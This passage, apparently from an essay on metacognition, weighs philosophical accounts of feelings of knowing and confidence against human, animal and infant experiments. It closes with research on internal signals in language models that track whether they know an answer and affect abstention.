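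The same reasoning applies to Ben. His feeling of knowing makes him search his memory, and searching is useful only if it is likely to succeed. So the feeling could represent that the search will succeed, in which case it is mistaken. Whether a search would succeed depends on what Anna and Ben have each learned as well as on the question, so Shea can explain why their feelings concern their own memories.

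Perner could still say that the feeling's function is to detect questions that are hard for the person who has the feeling. If a question is hard for Ben exactly when his search is likely to fail, both descriptions count the same feelings as mistaken. The feeling would also affect Ben's behaviour in the same way under either description. Shea's theory therefore allows for nonconceptual metarepresentation but does not prove that the feeling represents memory rather than difficulty.

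### Confidence, consistency and agreement

Koriat's research on confidence complicates the idea that these feelings represent success. He found that when people chose between two answers to a question, they were more confident in answers they gave consistently when asked again, and in answers most other people gave. For questions that most people got wrong, those who chose the wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who chose the right one.

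Koriat proposes that each person thinks of a few considerations from a pool that people largely share, chooses the answer that most of those considerations support, and is more confident the more they agree. Suppose that 70 percent of the considerations in the pool support Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia, and that each person thinks of three at random. About 78 percent of people will then choose Sydney. If a person's confidence is the share of her considerations that support her answer, it will average 81 percent for Sydney and 71 percent for Canberra. Someone who thinks of three new considerations each time she is asked will also choose Sydney about 78 percent of the time. The same process could therefore explain why people are more confident in answers that they give consistently and in answers that others share.

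If feelings represented whatever they correlated with best, confidence would represent agreement rather than truth. People who were sure that Sydney was Australia's capital would not be making a mistake, as long as most people agreed with them. This is a reason to distinguish what a feeling indicates from what it has the function of representing, just as a smoke alarm that is usually set off by toast still has the function of detecting fires.

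The findings partly support Proust, because people can register how well their considerations agree without checking whether those considerations are true or thinking about them as mental states. The findings do not support her stronger claim that feelings depend only on properties of the vehicle, because to register that three considerations agree, the brain has to use information about which answer each one favours.

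Perner's view also has some support, since much of what determines confidence is the same for everyone who faces the question. But these shared factors cannot explain why Anna and Ben feel differently when only one of them has learned the answer.

The findings raise a harder problem for Shea. He accepts that feelings of rightness depend partly on how many other people share an answer, and that these feelings are an imperfect guide to whether the answer is correct. Because the majority is usually right, he can say that agreement is only a cue and that the feeling's function is to represent reliability. But he also suggests that other people's reactions may be the most important influence on how the feeling develops. If people learn it mainly from others' approval, its function might be to represent what others will accept. Shea's view would then be closer to Carruthers's idea that such feelings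 estimate a payoff, since people want approval.

An experimenter could test this by training people on questions that most people get wrong and telling them after each one the correct answer and the most popular answer. If their confidence on similar questions came to follow correctness, that would support Shea. If it continued to follow popularity after long training, the feeling might be about approval instead.

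## Consciousness and the claim to a middle grade of self-awareness

A feeling of knowing might concern a person's own memory without making her aware of herself. Having it seems to involve more than the reflex that narrows her pupils in bright light, but less than the thought "I have a poor memory for names". Proust's 2013 book is subtitled *Mental Agency and Self-Awareness*, and the animals and infants it describes would fall between these two cases. Whether such a middle grade of self-awareness exists depends on whether the feeling has to be conscious and whether it has to involve a self.

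### Three grades

At the lowest grade, a creature regulates its own processes without any access to its own state. Nagel's example of shifting from sight to touch at dusk belongs here, since feelings of certainty or uncertainty play no part in the shift. At the middle grade, a creature is sensitive to its own cognitive state but has no concept of itself or of a mind. A monkey that declines a memory test because its memory of the picture is weak would be an example. At the highest grade, a creature thinks about itself as a thinker, as a student does when she decides she has not understood a chapter.

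The middle grade has to be sensitivity to a cognitive state, not just to any internal state. In a passage that Nagel quotes, Kornell asks whether a judgment based on an internal cognitive cue is any more impressive than one based on hunger. A hungry mouse is sensitive to its own state and needs no concept of itself, but nobody would call its hunger metacognition. The monkey's case must differ because its sensitivity helps it regulate its remembering.

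Metcalfe and the psychologist Lisa Son proposed a different set of levels in *Anoetic, noetic, and autonoetic metacognition* (2012). The terms come from Endel Tulving, who used them for kinds of consciousness that accompany different kinds of memory. In their scheme, anoetic metacognition involves judgments about something present, noetic metacognition involves judgments about something the person has in mind but that is not present, and autonoetic metacognition involves judgments that refer to the self.

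A monkey that declines to classify a pattern of dots on a screen is therefore making an anoetic judgment, and one that declines a test on a picture it saw a minute ago is making a noetic one. Both monkeys might be sensing their own uncertainty, so both could be at the middle grade. But a monkey looking at dots might be reacting only to the dots, whereas a monkey whose picture has gone must use something else, such as what it remembers. The line between anoetic and noetic metacognition thus indicates where the evidence for the middle grade gets stronger, not where the grade begins. (A noetic feeling can accompany an anoetic judgment, since people can feel unsure about dots they are looking at.)

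### From unconscious cues to deliberate choice

Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argued that noetic feelings link unconscious processes to deliberate control. People usually don't notice the cues that produce a feeling, and have little control over how much each cue counts. But once they have the feeling, they can weigh it against their goals and beliefs. In an exam, a student with a name on the tip of her tongue can keep searching for it or decide the question isn't worth the time.

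Koriat thinks that without a feeling, the same cues would affect behaviour directly. He gives the example of a woman with amnesia whose doctor, Édouard Claparède, pricked her hand with a pin. She later refused to shake hands with him, although she did not remember the pin. Koriat also cites an experiment in which students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate this result in 2012 when they timed the walking automatically.

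His evidence that people use their feelings includes a 1996 study with Morris Goldsmith. In one phase, students had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence. In another, they chose which answers to volunteer, under payoffs that rewarded accuracy. The average gamma correlation between a student's confidence in an answer and her willingness to volunteer it was .97 on recall questions and .93 on recognition questions. In another experiment, people relied heavily on their confidence even when it was a poor guide to which answers were right.

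Keith Thiede and John Dunlosky found in 1999 that the same feeling of confidence can lead people to opposite study choices, depending on their goals. People who wanted to learn as many items as possible chose to restudy those they felt least sure of remembering, while people who wanted to learn only a few chose those they felt surest of.

These studies are good evidence that people combine confidence with their goals. They are weaker evidence that confidence must be conscious to do this, because an unconscious estimate of success could cause both the rating and the choice. Koriat also describes evidence that feelings partly result from behaviour. The longer people chose to study an item, the less confident they were of recalling it later, apparently because they took the effort as a sign of difficulty. He compares this to the theory that we feel fear because we run away. The feeling could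 still guide the next choice, but it would not have started the process.

### Errors that typists did not report

In a 2010 study, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated what skilled typists reported from how they typed. Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong* describes the task, in which college students saw 600 five-letter words one at a time and typed them. The computer sometimes corrected a mistake on the screen or inserted one the typist had not made. The results were as follows:

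| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Slower typing afterwards? | What the typist tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No | No mistake |
| Mistake | Mistake | Yes | A mistake |
| Mistake | Correct word | Yes | No mistake |
| Correct word | Mistake | No | A mistake |

Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors in two ways, which Memory Key's *Typing test reveals two processes in error detection* calls an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop registers keystrokes and slows typing after a mistake, and the outer loop uses the screen and supports conscious reports. In Science News' *The fingers don’t lie*, Logan describes the slowing as a kind of automatic assessment of performance.

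The typists may still have felt slightly that something was wrong, but trusted the screen when it showed the right word. Researchers could test this by hiding the screen and asking typists how sure they were of each word. Whatever disrupted a typist's movements and caused the mistake may also have slowed the next keystrokes, in which case the slowing would not be a response to the mistake.

Even if the typists did detect their errors unconsciously, this monitoring is not clearly metacognition by Proust's standard, because typing a word is an attempt to move the fingers correctly rather than to get information. The study is better evidence for unconscious monitoring of action than of thought.

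### Unconscious feelings of knowing

Reder's experiments concern memory. In *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, Spehn and Reder (2000) replied to Koriat that people usually monitor their knowledge without being aware of it. In their view, an early feeling of knowing determines whether a person tries to retrieve an answer or works it out. The person becomes aware of this feeling only if it stays strong while the search fails, as in a tip-of-the-tongue state.

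In a 1987 study by Reder, people read stories and judged whether statements about them were plausible. For one group, 80 percent of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, so searching memory for the statement was a good strategy. For another group, only 20 percent had appeared, so it was usually better to work out whether the statement made sense. Response times indicated that the groups adopted different strategies. In the last four stories, the proportion was 50 percent for both groups, and their response times became similar. But participants said they had not noticed their strategies, the proportion of statements taken from the story, or any change in that proportion.

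Participants could have had a conscious feeling about each statement without noticing these things. Someone may feel that a statement is familiar without keeping track of how many statements feel that way. Spehn and Reder reply that if people had completely forgotten such feelings by the end of the experiment, it is doubtful that the feelings were ever conscious. This reply is weak, because people forget many things they were conscious of. A driver who saw and stopped at each red light on the way to work may be unable to say later which lights were red.

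Spehn and Reder also discuss a 1997 experiment by Christian Schunn, Reder and colleagues. Participants saw some arithmetic problems many times but could try to answer them, or study the answers, on only two of every seven occasions. How often they chose retrieval depended on how often they had seen the problem, although their accuracy depended on how often they had seen the answer. This is good evidence that familiarity guides the choice, but it does not show whether people felt the familiarity.

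Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000), in *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, similarly suggest that exposure to the parts of a question could produce a conscious feeling of knowing, which then guides a deliberate choice. They prefer the term "unconscious monitoring" to "unconscious feeling of knowing" because they think feelings are always conscious, even when their causes are not. They accept that unconscious monitoring may exist, in which case Koriat's theory would have to include it.

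### Judging errors about unseen digits

In a 2013 study, Lucie Charles and colleagues tested whether people can evaluate a decision about something they did not see. A digit appeared briefly, followed by a mask that made it hard to see. Participants quickly decided whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then said whether they had seen it and whether they had made a mistake. Even when they said they had not seen the digit, they detected their mistakes better than chance. The error-related negativity, the voltage change that Goupil and Kouider looked for in infants, appeared only when participants had seen the digit.

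People differ in what they call "unseen". Some may have glimpsed part of a digit and used the glimpse to judge their answer. Even if they saw nothing, they may have consciously felt that they had made a mistake. This is possible under Koriat's theory, in which people can have a conscious feeling without being aware of its cause. The study therefore suggests that people need not be conscious of what they are judging, but it leaves open whether their evaluation was conscious.

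### What "awareness" requires

In these disputes, the word "awareness" can obscure the differences between three things. An unfelt signal affects what a person does without being part of her experience. A felt state is part of her experience, even if she doesn't think about it. She may also recognize a felt state as her own, as when she thinks "I'm unsure". The table below compares what different authors require for metacognition and for awareness.

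| Author | Least that metacognition requires | What awareness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spehn and Reder | An unfelt signal, if metacognition need not be conscious | A felt state |
| Proust | A signal that regulates the search for information | A felt state |
| Koriat | A felt state, for judgments based on experience | A felt state |
| Nagel | A felt state that the person takes to concern her own mind | A felt state for the feeling, and a self-attribution for its use |
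| Carruthers | A judgment about one's own uncertainty | That judgment |

Proust's position is less settled than the table suggests. According to OECS, dualists appeal to conscious experience to distinguish metacognition from processes such as keeping one's balance, but Proust's example of squinting does not fit that criterion. If unfelt signals are enough for metacognition, the typists and Reder's participants support her view that it needs no concepts, but not the claim that it is a middle grade of *awareness*.

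Thinking about one's own mind may not require consciousness either. The philosophers George Graham and Joseph Neisser, also replying to Koriat, saw no reason why a belief about one's own beliefs could not be unconscious. For example, a man might unconsciously believe both that his neighbours are hostile and that this opinion is unfair. Koriat and Levy-Sadot leave the possibility open. If such beliefs exist, the three grades do not form a single scale from less to more conscious, because a person could think about herself without feeling anything, and an animal that does not think about itself could still feel uncertain.

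### Concerning oneself without representing oneself

The philosopher François Recanati argues that a mental state can concern its owner without representing her, because how she gets the information determines whom it concerns. For example, you can feel that your legs are crossed with your eyes closed. The sensation does not need to represent whose legs they are, because this sense gives you information only about your own body.

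Anna's feeling of knowing the capital of Burkina Faso could work in the same way. It needs to convey only that the capital can be recalled. Since the feeling comes from her own attempt to remember, it concerns her memory and not Ben's, even though it does not represent her. On this view, a monkey could be sensitive to its own remembering without representing itself.

The idea may also help explain why students in the anagram study who had already read the solutions rated the anagrams as easier for other people. If a feeling of ease does not represent the person who has it, that person can readily take it as a sign that the anagram is easy for everyone. But the students could also have represented the ease as their own and mistakenly reasoned that others would find the anagrams just as easy.

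Anna does need to represent herself when she compares herself with someone else. If she and Ben are on the same quiz team and only one of them may answer, her feeling of knowing the capital is not enough to decide who should answer. She also has to distinguish her chance of remembering it from his.

José Luis Bermúdez accepts that creatures without concepts can be self-conscious, but he requires more than Recanati's idea provides. The creature must be part of what its mental state represents, and it must be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Perception can meet both conditions, since an animal running through a forest sees the trees stream past and so perceives its own movement as well as the trees. By this standard, a monkey that declines a memory test would have to register the difference between a change in the world and its own loss of a memory. Declining the test does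 not show that the monkey registers this difference, because it might decline whenever no picture comes to mind.

Kristina Musholt is stricter than Bermúdez about what counts as self-consciousness. She agrees that sensations like that of crossed legs carry information related to oneself, but does not think this amounts to representing oneself. In her view, representing oneself requires the ability to distinguish one's own states from other people's, which develops through interaction with them. By her standard, a feeling of knowing is not yet self-consciousness, even if it is conscious and always concerns the person who has it.

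Researchers could look for the contrast she requires by extending Goupil and colleagues' study of infants who ask for help. They could vary both whether the infant remembers where the toy is and whether the parent saw someone hide it. Infants who are sensitive only to their own uncertainty should ask whenever they have forgotten. Infants who can also compare their information with their parent's should ask mainly when they have forgotten and the parent saw the hiding. Infants might also show this second pattern because they have learned that parents who were watching are more helpful, so researchers would have to test them in a situation new to them.

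### Difficulty as the first step of a rule

Langland-Hassan's rule is that someone who finds a question very difficult should believe that she does not know the answer. Following it would turn sensitivity to difficulty into self-knowledge. The rule extends Evans's method of finding out what one believes by considering the world. An animal could sense the difficulty, but only a creature with a concept of knowledge could conclude that it does not know the answer.

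The middle grade would then be a component of the highest one. Proust dismisses self-knowledge gained by Evans's method as shallow and purely verbal. Langland-Hassan asks what a deeper kind would enable people to do. Proust suggests that it helps them resist impulses and reject what conflicts with their values. Langland-Hassan replies that a strong competing desire could stop an impulse without thought about one's own mind. He would like to see a nonverbal task that tests specifically for concepts of one's own mind, but he knows of none.

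His rule gives the wrong result for a tip-of-the-tongue state. The woman trying to name the actor finds the question very difficult, yet she rightly believes she knows the answer. For the rule to work here, "difficult" would have to mean that she is unlikely to find the answer however long she searches, not that the search is hard work. But a weak feeling of knowing indicates the same thing. The rule may therefore describe how people use noetic feelings to learn about themselves, rather than an alternative to those feelings.

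Using the rule to explain why judgments of difficulty are relevant to metacognition raises another problem. By Evans's method, someone who sees that it is raining can conclude that she believes it is raining. Seeing rain is the first step towards this self-knowledge, but it isn't metacognition. Langland-Hassan could reply that judging difficulty, unlike seeing rain, is closely connected to thinking of oneself as someone who can be wrong. But a monkey may not think of itself that way, so this connection does not explain why its judgment would count as metacognition.

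Even if sensing difficulty is part of the highest grade, it could still be a capacity of its own. Walking is part of many dances, and animals that never dance can walk. Arango-Muñoz describes two rules that would allow a feeling to have this kind of independent role:

- If you have a feeling of knowing, try to remember.
- If you have a feeling of knowing, believe that you can remember.

People often act on a feeling without forming a belief about themselves. They can also form the belief without acting on it, as when someone late for a train believes she has forgotten something but doesn't go back to check. The rule for acting on a feeling is good if it leads to successful searches, and the rule for forming a belief from the feeling is good if it leads to reliable beliefs about oneself. Arango-Muñoz thinks monkeys and young children may be able to use the first rule without the second. He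 warns that talk of following rules only approximates the processes involved. Still, this description shows how a feeling could contribute to self-knowledge in adults and guide behaviour without it in animals.

### When the middle grade is a real kind

The middle grade is a real kind if its cases share features that let us predict something further about them. If they share only their position between a reflex and a thought about oneself, "middle grade" is just a label, like "animals larger than a mouse and smaller than a horse".

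For the middle grade to be a real kind, the creature's signal must vary with its own cognition even when the task and reward stay the same. In Kepecs's experiment, the rats' neurons fired differently after right and wrong choices about the same odour, before the rats learned the outcome. The signal must also be able to guide more than one response. Otherwise, it could be part of a fixed adjustment, like relying more on touch at dusk. Kornell and colleagues' 2007 study offers some support, since monkeys used a response that signalled uncertainty in new tasks and, in a separate experiment, learned to request hints when they needed them. A stronger test would be to silence a suspected brain signal and see whether an animal became worse at declining tests, asking for hints and deciding how long to wait.

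The signal must also be able to guide the creature without any thought about its own mind. If Nagel is right that a feeling can guide people's thinking only when they take it to be about their own mental state, no creature could use the middle grade without already having the highest. The weak relation between preschoolers' button use and their false-belief scores is some evidence against Nagel's view, though the children may still have had a simpler concept of knowledge.

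These conditions would establish a middle grade of sensitivity to one's own cognition, but a middle grade of awareness also requires the signal to be felt. If feelings matter in the way Koriat thinks, they should allow a creature to use the same confidence differently as its goals change. Researchers could adapt Thiede and Dunlosky's study by letting monkeys choose some pictures to see again before a memory test. With one background colour, a monkey would earn a reward for choosing pictures it was likely to forget, and with another, for choosing pictures it was likely to remember. A monkey that switched correctly with new pictures would be using its confidence flexibly. This would support Koriat's account only if unfelt signals could not produce the same flexibility, and experiments on people would have to establish that first.

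## What trained networks have that resembles a noetic feeling

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word. If someone asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, one model may answer "Ouagadougou", another may make up a city, and a third may answer "I don't know". For the third reply to be reliable, something in the model has to distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot.

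The words "I'm not sure" from a language model are harder to interpret than a monkey's refusal to take a memory test. The model learned from human writing, which contains many remarks about knowing and forgetting, so it may only be imitating people who are unsure, which the monkey can't be doing.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models (LLMs) have metacognition, partly because they use the word differently. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition. Some researchers use the term only when a model evaluates its competence from its internal states, while others use it whenever a model revises its own output.

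### Four tests

A signal in a network would resemble a noetic feeling in how it works if it met four conditions:

- It varies with what the network can do, and not just with the question.
- It arises even when nobody asks the network about its own knowledge.
- It changes later processing, such as whether the network retrieves a fact or declines to answer.
- Past success and failure shaped it.

A signal that only registered how hard a question is for most people would fail the first condition, since it would be the same for Anna and Ben. The second condition is meant to exclude imitation of human remarks about knowledge. The third excludes signals that researchers can detect but the network does not use. The fourth is based on the idea that people trust cues such as ease because those cues have gone along with being right.

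A network could meet all four conditions without its signal being pleasant or unpleasant, and without feeling anything.

### A score for whether a model can answer

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured what they call a functional feeling of knowing. They asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the replies "yes" and "no":

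Score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model also answers the question itself, so researchers can check whether its answers are right more often when the score is high.

They measure this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the invented example with letter strings, the feeling was stronger for the recognized string in six of the nine pairs and tied in two, so the AUROC is (6 + 1) / 9, or about 0.78. Like gamma, AUROC does not measure overall overconfidence.

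Most of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The AUROC was 0.519 for the smallest, barely better than chance, and 0.819 for the largest. None of these models is among the most capable available, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

To find where the score arises, Fu and colleagues scrambled the part of the question that names its subject. They restored the model's original internal activity one layer at a time and checked whether its yes/no judgment returned. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues had used this method to trace stored facts to layers about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues take the difference to suggest that the score is a judgment about what the model has stored, rather than part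 of recalling it.

The later location may arise only because a network has to prepare a one-word reply somewhere near its output, whatever the reply is about. Researchers could check this by tracing a different yes/no judgment about the same question, such as whether it concerns a living person. If that judgment also peaked at two-thirds of the depth, the location would not be evidence of self-evaluation.

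### Whether the score tracks the model or the question

Fu and colleagues next trained seven models on facts to see whether the score would keep up with what the models could answer.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 22 | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 | 41 | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 | 51 | 0.739 | 0.519 |
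| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 60 | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66 | 72 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 72 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 76 | 0.672 | 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. Most of the falls are small, and Fu and colleagues report no margins of error for them. But when Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different setup, AUROC also fell in five of the six Qwen models.

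The score may have reflected how hard a question looked rather than whether the model could answer it. Learning a fact makes a question answerable without making it look easier, so a score based on apparent difficulty would become a worse guide after training. But such a score should also stay the same, and it did not. The error rates that Fu and colleagues report imply that the 7B model judged that it could answer about 66 percent of the questions before training and only 51 percent afterwards, although it could now answer more of them. Training on facts therefore disturbed the score itself, but this does not show what the score had measured, since training could disturb a judgment of difficulty as easily as a self-evaluation.

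The score also depends on cues much like those that affect people. Fu and colleagues tested a 7B model that they had trained to judge whether it could answer a question. With the question alone, its average score was 0.60 and its accuracy was 41 percent. Adding unrelated words before the question cut the score to 0.18, but accuracy was 42 percent. Adding related but false sentences instead raised the score to 0.77, while accuracy was 40 percent. Similarly, wrong letters strengthened the feeling of knowing in Koriat's participants.

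They also looked at 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The average score was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when at least four-fifths of them matched, much as people are more confident in answers they give consistently. But only 31 questions were in the second group, and the overall correlation was weak. Without an untrained model for comparison, these tests can't show whether training produced the sensitivity to cues. They do show that the score depends on more than the question, but some of what it depends on has little to do with whether the model will succeed.

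The score also changes as a model reasons. Fu and colleagues asked an untrained 7B model, at various points while it wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, whether it could solve the problem. The score predicted the model's final yes/no judgment better at later points in the solution. The AUROC for this prediction measures how early the model settles on a judgment, not whether the judgment is correct.

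A separate analysis of the trained model compared the score with correctness on 440 problems. AUROC was 0.60 with only the question, 0.74 with three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. By the end, the model was judging a solution it had already written, so the last figure measures something closer to a feeling of being right than to a feeling of knowing.

A stricter test is to compare several attempts at the same problem. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked models to rate their chance of success before solving a problem and their confidence after each attempt. Both ratings predicted correctness across different problems. But confidence often varied little between attempts at the same problem, and it did not reliably identify the best one. The neurons in Kepecs's rats, by contrast, fired differently after right and wrong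 choices about the same odour. The models' ratings seem to depend more on the problem than on the particular attempt, though confidence may also vary little because repeated attempts often end in the same answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

A yes/no score exists only because someone asked for it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal that arises without such a request. They found it using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

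Researchers gave small models from Google's Gemma 2 family statements to complete about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features in the models were active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only for unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. None of the statements were about what the model knew. The features were also present before Google had trained the models to converse or to decline questions.

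The features for unknown names were more active for songs released after the models' training than for songs the models had learned about. Millions of people may know a hit that came out too late to be in a model's training data, so this result is better evidence than the yes/no score that a signal depends on what a particular network has learned rather than on how hard a question is for people.

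When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smallest model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the feature for known names led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. These changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point in the network, so they show what the features can do but not what they usually do. But removing the unknown-name feature's influence from the network made the model decline far less often, which suggests that the feature normally contributes to those refusals.

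The unknown-name feature also made later parts of the network rely less on the name when retrieving facts. It therefore affected retrieval as well as the reply, much as a weak feeling of knowing can stop someone from searching her memory. The features had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. A signal can evidently guide what a model does without much affecting what it reports about itself, as also seems to happen in three-year-olds.

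### Familiar names and missing facts

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin.

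This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher.

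The mistake resembles Ben's false feeling that he knew the capital of Burkina Faso, and the effect of familiar words in Reder's experiment. But its cause may differ from that of some human illusions. In the false-fame experiments, people apparently misattributed familiarity, whereas the model may just lack a good way to distinguish knowing about a person from knowing the particular fact.

The Anthropic researchers found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

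### Signals that do not guide behaviour

A model can contain a signal of familiarity and still answer almost every question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes models of up to 11 billion parameters that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. Researchers could tell invented athletes from known ones almost perfectly by examining the models' internal activity. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused only twice and hedged once.

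The nearest human parallel may be people with prosopagnosia, who sweat slightly more at familiar faces they cannot identify. But the network may not use a pattern that researchers can read from it. For instance, a rare name might produce distinctive activity only because the network has trouble predicting its spelling.

A model of about this size can decline to answer. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones and 7 of 42 known ones. It treated obscure and invented athletes much alike, so it was apparently responding to familiarity rather than to whether the person existed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that altering a familiarity signal in this model changed how often it declined, although the signal might partly reflect popularity or the form of the names.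 A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, represents whether a question has an answer separately from its own tendency to decline.

Cao and colleagues argue that stronger models also fail to act on what they can report. In nine models, confidence predicted correctness but was not consistently related to how long the models reasoned. They then built an external program that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or have the model try again. Over 1,859 difficult problems, accuracy rose from 48.3 to 56.9 percent, with an average of 2.4 attempts. Always making four attempts and combining them gave 53.7 percent and cost nearly twice as much.

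The program's success suggests that the ratings contain information about when another attempt is worthwhile. However, the program also gave the model information about what it had been uncertain about in earlier attempts, which may have contributed to the success.

The evidence from the length of reasoning is weaker. As with the quiz contestant, confidence alone does not determine whether more thought is worthwhile. A model that managed its effort well might reason briefly about both easy and hopeless problems, and longest about those in between. Comparing only high and low confidence could miss that pattern.

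### Learning from right and wrong answers

Training adjusts a language model's parameters whenever the model predicts the next word badly, so errors shape everything in it. If that were enough to meet the last of the four conditions, every signal in the model would meet it. A signal that changed because it had been wrong about the model's own answers would be a closer parallel to learning which cues to trust.

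In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer trivia questions and, in separate conversations, to say whether they knew the answers. A model earned two points for a right answer and "yes", none for a wrong answer and "yes", and one for "no" whether its answer was right or wrong. If the score had depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no". The researchers made many slightly altered copies of each model and moved its parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

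Park and colleagues measured the result with a version of *d′*, the statistic used in the study of dots and words. Their version compares how often a model says "yes" to questions it gets right with how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. A value of 0 means the model's replies carry no information about its accuracy, and they treat 1 as moderate. Training raised the scores of five small models from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02.

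They also tested leading models from 2025 without training them. The percentages of "yes" replies below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Answers right (%) | "Yes" when right (%) | "Yes" when wrong (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 95 | 77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 97 | 88 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 84 | 53 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 36 | 23 | 15 | 0.29 |
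| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 51 | 71 | 31 | 1.02 |

Even the best of the large models classed more than half of the questions it got wrong as questions it could answer. After training, the small Qwen model separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than any of the large models, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The comparison may favour the small model, because the few questions that strong models miss could be especially deceptive, like the question about Australia's capital.

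The learning carried over to a format not used in training, in which the 3B model could write "I don't know" instead of an answer. After training, it answered correctly when it had known the answer, or declined when it had not, on 78 percent of questions, up from 60 percent. This suggests that it had learned more than when to say "yes" to one particular question.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a model could evaluate facts it had only just learned. They trained a 1.5B model on half of a set of questions about fictional events, after which it answered about half of the set correctly. At first its judgments barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a *d′* of 0.20. After the model was trained to evaluate its own answers to ordinary trivia, *d′* was 0.65. Because the events were fictional, the model could not have relied on anything it had read about them earlier. Park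 and colleagues suggest that the test rules out cue familiarity, but it does not, because learning an answer also makes the names in the question more familiar.

What a model learns about its own accuracy can go out of date. Fu and colleagues trained a component to judge whether a model could answer a question, then taught the model new facts in further rounds. The component's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when they left it unchanged, but stayed near 0.80 when they retrained it each time. Such training does not always work. In two older Llama 2 models, AUROC remained at 0.50 even after training in judgment, although the models could answer most of the questions.

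### A procedural signal or a classifier

On one reading of these results, networks have learned a procedural signal much like the one Proust describes. It draws on cues that usually accompany success, and it affects retrieval and replies without the network having to think about its own knowledge. On the other reading, the network contains only a classifier that sorts inputs into kinds such as "familiar name" and "unfamiliar name", and the network has no stake in the outcome.

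Sorting inputs does not by itself count against the first reading, since the neurons in Kepecs's rats could also be said to sort choices into those likely to be right and those likely to be wrong. The two readings lead to different predictions because they differ on whether the signal is about the network's own chances of being right and whether the network can use it in more than one way.

| Experiment | If it is a procedural signal | If it is a classifier of inputs |
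|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model read equally often about the same people but learn different facts about them | Each copy declines the questions whose answers it has not learned | Both copies decline the same questions |
| A model gains a new option, such as looking up an answer | It uses the option mainly when the signal is weak | It needs separate training to connect the signal with the option |
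| Researchers remove the signal | Refusals, looking things up and checking all become less appropriate | Only the response that training had connected to the signal changes |

The first experiment would repeat the comparison between Anna and Ben with familiarity held constant. Park and colleagues came closest to this with their fictional facts, but they did not control for familiarity in this way. On the second prediction, the transfer to "I don't know" favours a procedural signal, but in the models that wrote biographies of invented athletes, the signal was not connected even to refusal. On the third, Ferrando and colleagues found effects on both refusal and the retrieval of facts, not just on a single learned response.

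Changing the penalty for errors would be a less clear test. A model might become more cautious because it had read the instruction and used what it had learned about caution from human writing, just as Ackerman's participants could reason about her payoffs.

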